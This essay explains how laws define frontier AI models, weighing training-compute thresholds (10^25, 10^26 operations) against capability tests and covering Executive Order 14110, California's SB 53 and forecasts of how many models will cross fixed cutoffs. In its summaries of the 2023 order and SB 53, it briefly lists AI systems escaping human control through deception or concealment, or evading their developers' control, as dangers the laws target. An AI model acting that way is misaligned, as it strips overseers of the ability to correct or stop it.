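# Defining frontier AI models by capability or by training compute

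## What is a frontier model, and what does training compute measure?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means it can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. The models that qualify change as developers release better ones. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) listed seven frontier models in May 2026, five of which had appeared since the start of April. Official definitions now allow for this. The British government's 2023 definition compared a model with "today's most advanced models". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the 2024 version dropped the word "today's", so the standard now rises as models improve.

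That is good enough for conversation, but a law needs a more precise definition because legal duties depend on it. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models that rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California, for instance, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. In the European Union, developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties don't apply to models outside the legal definition, so developers need to know whether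 a model is covered, preferably before they pay to train it.

Most of these laws set their thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, at 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. The AI Kill Switch Act, still in a House committee in late November 2026, would instead cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

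### Counting the operations

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step in that process, such as a multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of those steps. Sexton compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

Training compute is a total number of operations, but it is easy to confuse with speed because chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) write that one Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI work, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that rate. At the same peak rate, 10^26 operations would take about ten thousand A100s a year.

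Nobody counts the steps one by one. For language models, a short formula gives a decent estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to find out how to correct the parameters takes roughly four more.

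Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example, because Meta published both inputs and its own total. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU cutoff and a little over a third of California's, so on compute alone the model meets the EU definition but not the Californian one. The formula also works for older models. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens give 3.15 × 10^23. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

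In one common design, the mixture of experts, a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only these active parameters in N. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token therefore counts as a 40-billion-parameter model, and its training compute is a tenth of what its full size would suggest.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The two methods can differ by more than that. For one unnamed model in the Commission's annex, with a billion parameters,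 the hardware method gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations, assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed. For 6ND to give the same total, the developer would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest number in the annex. It seems more likely that the chips ran well below half their peak speed, or that the recorded hours included other work. An error of that size could put a model near the cutoff on the wrong side of it.

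### What goes into the total

Deciding which computation to count is harder. Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the first large run, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, including reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), and it shapes the model's skills and behaviour.

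Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They found that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Post-training can therefore change a model a great deal while adding little to the compute count. The argument for excluding it because it uses little compute also weakens as developers devote more compute to it.

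The European Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100 goes into the total. Distillation is an exception. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the parent model, so that it gains much of the parent's ability with relatively little computation. The developer need not count the computation that trained the parent. Distillation in some form is common. For example, Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models during post-training.

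A cutoff on training compute also leaves out inference compute, the computation used when a finished model answers or acts for its users. *LLMCarbon* (2023), a paper on the carbon footprint of language models, estimates that inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the number in training, because the model is only predicting. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 0.8 trillion operations per token. A model that works through a problem at length before answering uses far more inference compute and may well do better, but its training compute doesn't change.

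### Why capability tends to rise with compute

The case for counting operations at all rests on scaling laws. These are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. One widely used version, which *LLMCarbon* also adopts, is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. More parameters shrink the second term because a larger model can store more patterns, and more data shrink the third because they give the model more patterns to find. E stays fixed because it is the part of text that remains unpredictable however good the model is. Each tenfold increase in parameters or data reduces the loss by less than the one before, which is why people in the field talk about compute in powers of ten.

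The Llama 3 models roughly show how skills change with training compute. Meta trained versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens each, which by the formula took about 7 × 10^23, 6 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 operations. They scored 32.8%, 46.7% and 51.1% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. This is not a clean experiment, because these are finished models and the largest was used to improve the smaller ones. But scores on both tests rose with compute, and rose less between the second and third models than between the first and second.

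The same results also show that larger models do not always perform better. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B has nearly five times as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it scored lower on both MMLU and a test of competition mathematics. Data and method also affect performance. Under the scaling law, loss also depends on how compute is divided between parameters and data. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data has the same 6ND but generally a different loss, because the law's parameter and data terms shrink at different rates.

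### From compute to risk

Lawmakers care about risk, meaning the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Risk is very hard to measure, so capability serves as a proxy for it. Because testing capability takes time and expertise, compute serves as a proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler break this reasoning into three correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

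Training compute is only loosely related to capability. A particular skill can appear to jump suddenly as loss falls steadily, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Capability also depends on what a model is trained to do. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations purely to transcribe speech. If transcription is all it does well, the Commission does not treat it as general-purpose, however much compute its training used.

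The last link is probably the weakest, because so much of the risk depends on factors outside the model: how many people want to cause harm, how capable they are, and how well society can defend itself or recover. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the model than with other available tools. A model that recites a textbook on toxins may look alarming but provide no uplift. Similarly, California's law excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

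A chain of imperfect correlations produces a weaker one overall. For example, if each of the three correlations linking compute to risk were 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected the two, the overall correlation would be about 0.5. Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of training compute, still call it "a very crude proxy for risk".

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold can be set at any point along this chain. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold, as does *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

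A compute threshold is a cutoff in training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. It is easy to apply but only indirectly related to the harm a model could cause. Both publications propose it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a cutoff defined by what a model can do. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. This is one of the dangers from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which, along with cyberattacks, take up much of the discussion of frontier risk. Capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold in AI companies' own safety policies.

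A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. An AI equivalent might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind of threshold because they refer to the harm itself, but think current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. Frontier AI lacks aviation's long record of failures to learn from. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

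Both publications are mostly about decisions inside companies, such as whether a model needs more safeguards before release. A legal definition instead determines who owes any duties in the first place. A test that works well for company decisions may come too late, or cost too much, to use in a legal definition.

### Two ways for a cutoff to be wrong

A cutoff based on a proxy for risk will misclassify some models, covering some that do not pose the risk the law targets (over-inclusion) or missing some that do (under-inclusion).

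| | Model poses the risk | Model does not pose the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered by the law** | Correct: the duties apply where they are needed | Over-inclusive: the developer carries duties for a harmless model |
| **Not covered** | Under-inclusive: no duty to plan, test or report | Correct: the developer is left alone |

The columns refer to the risk the law addresses. A small image generator that people use to make fake intimate pictures does harm, but a law against mass-casualty attacks is not under-inclusive for leaving it out. Other laws can address that harm, such as the federal Take It Down Act, which Sexton discusses.

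Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which puts it above the compute threshold in Europe but below the one in California. Determining whether it has frontier capabilities requires testing it.

A lower compute cutoff covers more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, and raising it exempts some of both. To miss fewer dangerous models while also covering fewer harmless ones, lawmakers need a measure that tracks risk more closely than compute does, which is the main appeal of capability thresholds.

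The two errors also differ in their consequences. Over-inclusion costs developers money and can, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign abilities. Under-inclusion may mean that nobody outside the company examines a dangerous model before people start using it. How much over-inclusion a law can tolerate depends largely on what it requires for the models it covers. Heim and Koessler would attach only fairly light duties to a measure as rough as compute, chiefly notification and testing, and use the results to decide whether to add more burdensome ones.

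## Why do laws use compute, and where did 10^26 come from?

The figure of 10^26 operations entered American policy on October 30, 2023, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. The order directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models, so the order had to define those models. One definition described dangerous capabilities. The other used 10^26 operations as a threshold for training compute, which was to apply only until Commerce had settled on a more considered definition.

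### Two definitions in one order

The order's term was "dual-use foundation model", dual-use meaning that people can turn the same abilities to good or harmful ends. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, such a model learns from broad data, works across a wide range of contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety, or would do so after easy modifications. The order gave three examples:

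- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of targets by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- escaping human control or oversight through deception or concealment

A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities. That makes sense if the concern is what the model can do, since safeguards can fail and a thief can try to remove them. The parameter floor fits that concern less well, because a model with five billion parameters would have fallen outside the definition however good it was at designing pathogens.

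The text is fairly clear about what worried the government, but it would be hard to apply as a test because it does not specify how much easier a weapon must become or how little a "non-expert" knows. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that nobody can answer such questions as certainly as they can count operations. The order also asked for reports on training runs that companies were still planning, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

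The order therefore told Commerce to set and regularly update technical conditions for which models companies had to report. Until Commerce did so, companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls this a placeholder definition and points out that compute was the only test for general-purpose models while it applied. Developers had to report any such model above the threshold and none below it, regardless of how many of the three dangerous abilities it had.

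The reports covered the security of the training process, the ownership and protection of the finished model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behaviour. This provision did not require anyone to stop training or withhold a model. The order also required reports from the owners of large computing clusters, with a cutoff of 10^20 operations per second. About 320,000 A100 chips have that combined peak speed, and a cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

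### Why 10^26?

The order states the figure without explaining it. *Legal Considerations* plausibly suggests that 10^26 was chosen because it was a little more compute than developers had used for any model. When the Institute wrote the paper, about a year after the order, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. Developers would have no experience with a model above the cutoff, so it would be more likely to have abilities that nobody predicted. A second article from the Institute, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and reports no known model above it even after the order's revocation in January 2025.

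On this account, the figure marked the limit of people's experience with existing models, and was not an estimate of when models become dangerous. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the risk is at any given amount of compute. The choice was also practical, because a cutoff above every existing model puts no immediate burden on anyone and gives officials time to prepare before the first model crosses it.

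It does not give them long, though. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers close a twofold gap in six months and a fivefold gap in about fourteen. This matters more for a figure that stays in force for years than for a true placeholder, which an agency would replace or adjust before it became outdated.

The cutoff for biological models was lower because specialised scientific models need far less compute than general ones. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took minimal compute compared with leading language models. A cutoff of 10^26 would probably never have covered such models. The biological cutoff of 10^23 was a thousandth of the general one and about a third of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

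### What happened to the placeholder

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which studies industries that matter to national defence, sent a mandatory survey to firms it believed were developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024).

The Bureau kept the number when it had a clear chance to replace it. The proposal repeated the capability text almost word for word in its definitions, but a company's duty to notify the government depended on compute. A company would have to notify if it owned a large enough cluster, or if it was conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau would ask about weapons and cyberattacks only after a company had notified it. It invited comments on the cutoff and said that it expected to update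 it as technology advanced.

Most of the changes were to details. One multiplication followed by one addition would count as two operations, which is also the convention behind the factor of six in the training compute formula. Training would include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Models trained mainly on biological sequences would move to a separate survey.

The burden would have been modest by the standards of federal regulation. Companies would have notified the Bureau every quarter and answered its questions within 30 days. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the cutoffs for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that the survey would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The Bureau wrote that the cutoff for models "currently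 exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

The rule was never finalized under the order. In November 2024, it was still listed as a proposal in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. On taking office on January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110 through Order 14148, according to a presidential letter in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Another order required agencies to review everything they had done under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. *The role of compute thresholds*, written after the revocation, describes the proposed rule's fate as uncertain.

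No capability standard replaced 10^26 while Executive Order 14110 was in force. The closest federal successor is President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a classified benchmarking process based on cyber capabilities, with a definition due by August 1, 2026.

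This is a capability standard in the 2023 order's sense, but it is much narrower because it covers cyber capabilities and leaves out the other two dangers on the 2023 list. It is also part of a voluntary framework, in which developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies and give the government access to models that do. A company that doesn't take part has no obligations under it, so the new threshold does not serve the same purpose as the old figure, which determined who was legally required to report.

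### The case for compute

Officials relied on a compute threshold even though compute is a rough proxy for risk and they already had a capability definition. Both Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law and AI argue for using compute mainly because of what a regulator can know and when.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because planning the run involves deciding how large the model will be, how much data to use and which chips to reserve. Testers generally cannot measure capabilities until the model exists. A definition based on capabilities therefore comes too late for a law meant to protect a model from theft during training, or to warn officials that a powerful model is coming. Heim and Koessler rule out capability evaluations and risk estimates as a first filter for this reason, along with the number of users, which nobody knows before release.

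Training compute is also easy to calculate. The developer already has the few figures needed, whereas a serious capability test takes specialists, time and agreement about what to test. Heim and Koessler concede that there was no standard method for counting compute when they wrote, but think the details aren't critical while training runs are growing so quickly. Their argument has some force, since at fourfold growth a year, a 30% error in the count amounts to a little over two months of growth. But for a developer whose model is just under the threshold, the choice of method decides whether the law applies.

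They also claim that compute is hard to manipulate. A company could get under a cutoff by training with fewer operations, but with the same design and training method, the model would generally be weaker and therefore less of a concern. A cutoff based on parameters alone would be easier to get around, because a developer could build a smaller model and train it on more data.

However, the qualification "with the same design and training method" matters because methods improve, and a better method yields the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler reply that this is a gradual advance in the field, not an attempt to dodge the law. That may well be true of most developers' motives, but a capable model below the cutoff escapes the duties whatever its developer intended. The claim therefore holds best over short periods and when the cutoff is kept up to date.

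Compute also costs money, so a high cutoff excludes most universities, individual researchers and small companies without a list of exemptions. *The role of compute thresholds* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 operations, up from two in 2017. A general cutoff at that level would have burdened many more developers, and given regulators many more reports to read, for models that had not posed extreme risks. As chips get cheaper, smaller organisations will be able to afford to train models above any fixed cutoff.

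The Institute, like Heim and Koessler, treats compute only as a first filter, and none of this implies that 10^26 operations make a model dangerous. Beyond notification and testing, Heim and Koessler would allow some precautionary safeguards to depend on compute, provided that a developer can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. Using compute only as a first filter strengthens the case for it, because a filter can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a ban. But the case depends on someone carrying out the second, more careful stage, because otherwise compute becomes the only test.

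### Who can check the number?

Heim and Koessler list external verification as another advantage of compute, though this seems the weakest part of their case in practice. They have in mind parties such as compute providers, which rent out chips and can confirm how much a customer used without learning how the model works. But if a developer trains in its own data centres, a regulator has no independent provider to ask and would need access to the developer's records or equipment.

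Outsiders without such access have a harder time calculating training compute. Anyone can reproduce the total for Llama 3.1 405B, but only because Meta published the inputs. For a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, outsiders may not have those inputs. *The role of compute thresholds* acknowledges that the training compute of many models is not public, so even the statement that no known model had passed 10^26 rested partly on estimates.

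Although the Commerce Department could compel answers, it published a range of zero to 15 companies. It may have kept the range wide deliberately, since it had promised to keep the answers confidential. The public could not tell from the proposed rule whether the cutoff applied to any company.

The 2023 order's separate reporting duty for clusters gave officials a partial check on developers' compute figures. An official who knows a cluster's peak speed and the length of a training run can calculate the most operations the run could have used, and can question a developer whose figure is implausible. Unlike a ship's length, compute can be verified only by someone with the legal power to see the records. A law that uses developers' own figures without providing that access relies on their honesty.

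### How the states took up the figure

The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order because state legislators had already started to use it. California's first attempt, SB 1047, also began from 10^26, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened a working group on frontier models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts in *SB 53* (2025). The group's work led to a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review.

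SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in the order. The total must include later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Heim and Koessler had advised against counting this later compute, but including it keeps the figure meaningful as developers put more of their compute into post-training. For instance, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning exceeds California's threshold, but would fall below it if only pre-training counted.

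The law applies to a "frontier developer" from the start of training, based on the compute it has used or intends to use. A small firm that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is probably not covered, because the wording refers to the developer's own use of computing power. This is somewhat arguable, because the model's total compute includes the original training run.

The dangers listed in the 2023 order reappear in SB 53 as risks for developers to look for once their training compute brings them within the law, not as part of the definition of a frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful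 human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A second test divides the covered developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to this group.

| Subject | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
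| **Report on releasing a model** | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| **Critical safety incidents** | Report them to the state | Same |
| **Safety framework** | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| **Risks from use inside the company** | No duty to send assessments | Send the state summaries, normally every three months |
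| **False or misleading statements** | Must not mislead about catastrophic risk | Also must not mislead about compliance with its own framework |

The framework adds a capability test to the Californian system. In it, a large developer must explain, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. This looks quite like the arrangement that Heim and Koessler recommended, in which compute determines which developers must examine their models and capabilities determine how they respond to the findings. In California, though, the developer writes the capability thresholds itself and so largely controls the second stage.

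The revenue test is meant to spare developers that cannot afford a compliance department. It does that reasonably well, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. It counts revenue and not money raised from investors, so a new company with several billion dollars in funding and almost no sales could train a model far above 10^26 operations and owe only the lighter duties. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028. The revenue need not come from AI, and affiliates' revenue is included, so a big company can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

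New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same $500 million revenue test, and New York also uses the 10^26 cutoff. New York legislators amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, before its start date of January 1, 2027, to remove a minimum training cost and a clause on distilled models that older accounts still describe. The American Enterprise Institute defends the transparency-based approach that all three states have taken, arguing that AI changes too quickly for more prescriptive rules.

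California's legislators acknowledged in the findings at the start of SB 53 that their definition might miss some future risks. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

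## How does a fixed cutoff come to cover too many models?

A cutoff of 10^26 operations was at first higher than the training compute of any known model, so it could not cover a harmless one. But developers train larger models every year while the number in the statute stays the same, so models far less capable than the best of their time begin to cross it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run of 2023 used about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the American cutoff. This table extrapolates from there:

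| Year | Largest run at fivefold growth | Multiple of 10^26 | Share of the largest run needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 0.5 | Out of reach |
| 2024 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 2025 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 12.5 | 8% |
| 2026 | 6.25 × 10^27 | 62.5 | 1.6% |

By 2026 the largest run would be about 60 times the cutoff, so a developer could cross it with less than 2% of that run's compute. The multiple depends heavily on the growth rate, and Epoch's range of fourfold to sixfold a year puts it between 32 and 108.

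In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is five times the cutoff, well short of the sixty times this extrapolation gives. Developers now publish less about how they train their models, which probably explains some of the gap. Growth may also have slowed, or may soon slow. Epoch has warned that once the top companies hold a much larger share of the world's computing power, they can't expand much faster than the total supply does. With slower growth, the cutoff would still come to cover too many models, but later.

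### Spending and chip prices

Training runs grow mainly because developers spend more on them. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), spending on hardware for the largest run roughly triples each year, while chips deliver about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar as the year before. Epoch also expects runs to last slightly longer each year. Together, these three trends increase training compute about 4.4-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold trend Epoch uses in its projections.

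Higher spending and cheaper chips bring different developers under the law. Higher spending mostly affects big companies. A company that can afford a run of 10^28 operations can also afford several smaller models at 10^26 or 10^27, and the law covers those too. Cheaper chips eventually bring in smaller firms, but quite slowly. The hardware cost of a given run falls 1.3-fold a year, or about 23%, so it takes nearly nine years to fall to a tenth.

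A cutoff of 10^25 operations reaches smaller firms much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, 10^25 operations would cost around ten million dollars, which a well-funded startup can pay.

### How many models would cross the line?

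*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each cutoff by the end of 2028. It uses Epoch's dataset of notable models to build scenarios for how each year's new models will be spread across levels of training compute. It then simulates releases under those scenarios and counts the models above any chosen cutoff. Epoch's own projection combines six inputs, including the cost of the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year and the number that come close to the largest.

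| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | – | About 80 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

All of these are running totals, so they can only rise. The ranges are not comparable, because those in the top row are 90% intervals, while Epoch's run from a "conservative" scenario, in which investment levels off, to an "aggressive" one, in which it booms and spreads across many developers. If Epoch's figure for 2028 refers to the start of the year, as its 2027 and 2030 figures do, Epoch's forecast reaches 80 models about a year before the other does. That is fairly close agreement, given that such models barely existed when researchers made the forecasts, but the two share a dataset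 and so may share its errors.

I would put more weight on the direction than on the totals.

The data in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* run from 2017 to 2023, and no model in that period used 10^26 operations, so the forecast of 81 is entirely an extrapolation. Epoch's median scenario assumes someone builds a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030.

The totals may also be too low. Epoch counts only publicly known models that are notable, for example because they are highly cited or widely used. That includes most models near the frontier but misses many further down. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations, but its projection method would have counted only 84. The same undercount will affect the 10^26 cutoff as it falls further behind the largest runs. Epoch also counts only one model per new training run, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as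 one because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A law that counted such models separately would cover more.

A fixed cutoff would cover far fewer companies than models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 operations. A dozen developers made them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19. The number of companies matters more under laws like California's, where a developer writes one safety framework however many models it has, than where a developer must test each model separately.

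Raising the cutoff once would help only briefly. In Epoch AI's median projection, models start to pass 10^27 about a year after they start to pass 10^26, and more than 100 have passed 10^27 by 2030. Epoch's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. On that trend, even 10^28 would soon be far below the compute used for the largest models.

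### Grok 3, above the line for good

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and rates the estimate as high-precision. It was the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26. One early user quoted in *Go Grok Yourself*, a roundup of reactions to the launch, thought its performance looked state of the art. At that point the cutoff was doing its job, because it picked out a model that was both unusually large and among the best available.

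Many newer models have since overtaken Grok 3. Most of the models on Sexton's list of May 2026 were more than a year newer than Grok 3, and xAI itself had moved on to Grok 4. By September, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, was describing Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly at the frontier (in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). That description would exclude xAI's newest models as well as Grok 3.

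The compute xAI used to train Grok 3 will always be 4.6 times the American cutoff. A company that trained an equivalent model today with the same compute would be a frontier developer in California. If it had the same revenue as the developer of the best model in the world, it would have to produce the same report on release.

### A cutoff that moves with the largest run

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also examines a relative cutoff, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. This cutoff rises as the largest run grows. The median forecast is therefore stable at 14 to 16 new models a year, whereas under a fixed cutoff the number of new models increases every year.

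Under a relative cutoff, a model could also leave the law's scope as it ages. If the training compute of the largest run grows fivefold a year, the model with the largest run would fall below a tenth of the new largest after about 17 months. A model released with a fifth of the largest run's compute would fall below that line after about five months. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the duties end then or whether a model stays covered once it has qualified.

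The stable count depends on how many developers keep up with the leader. Epoch uses the same one-tenth criterion as an input to its projections, and its assumptions for 2030 range from 3 to 56 such models a year, with 11 in the median scenario. So 14 to 16 seems a reasonable guess, but it is too uncertain for a regulator to base hiring on.

The larger difficulty with a relative cutoff is that someone has to know the size of the largest run. If that is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26, the cutoff is 5 × 10^25, which is lower than the present American figure. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10^27, which would make the cutoff roughly 10^26. The extrapolation for 2026 would put the cutoff at about 6 × 10^26 and exempt both Grok 3 and Grok 4. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would be covered under the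 first two cutoffs and exempt under the third, and which one applied would depend on a competitor's trade secret.

A regulator with access to developers' records could solve this by publishing a figure each year. Even then, one company could exempt its rivals' models and its own older ones by completing a single enormous training run, even though those models would not have changed.

### Who bears the cost?

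Developers are the first to pay, because they have to test the model, document the results, prepare to report incidents and hire people who understand the law. Much of this costs about the same whatever the size of the company. If compliance cost $3 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.6% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales and 15% at one with $20 million.

Some small developers would respond by staying just under the cutoff. Others might give up training their own models and build on a larger company's, which would strengthen the companies the law was mainly written to restrain.

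The extra models also burden regulators and outside evaluators, mostly by taking up their attention. Epoch concludes that a fixed cutoff would require either more regulatory capacity or regular increases in the threshold. An office that can read ten reports carefully may only skim 200, and the few that describe a real danger could get less scrutiny than under a narrower law.

Sacks has made the best-known version of this complaint. In September 2026, he objected to having evaluators "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". In October, after Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft federal safety bill, he asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond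 Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he argued that the proposed cutoff was about 100 times below leading models and that the costs would fall most heavily on smaller developers, as EconoTimes reported.

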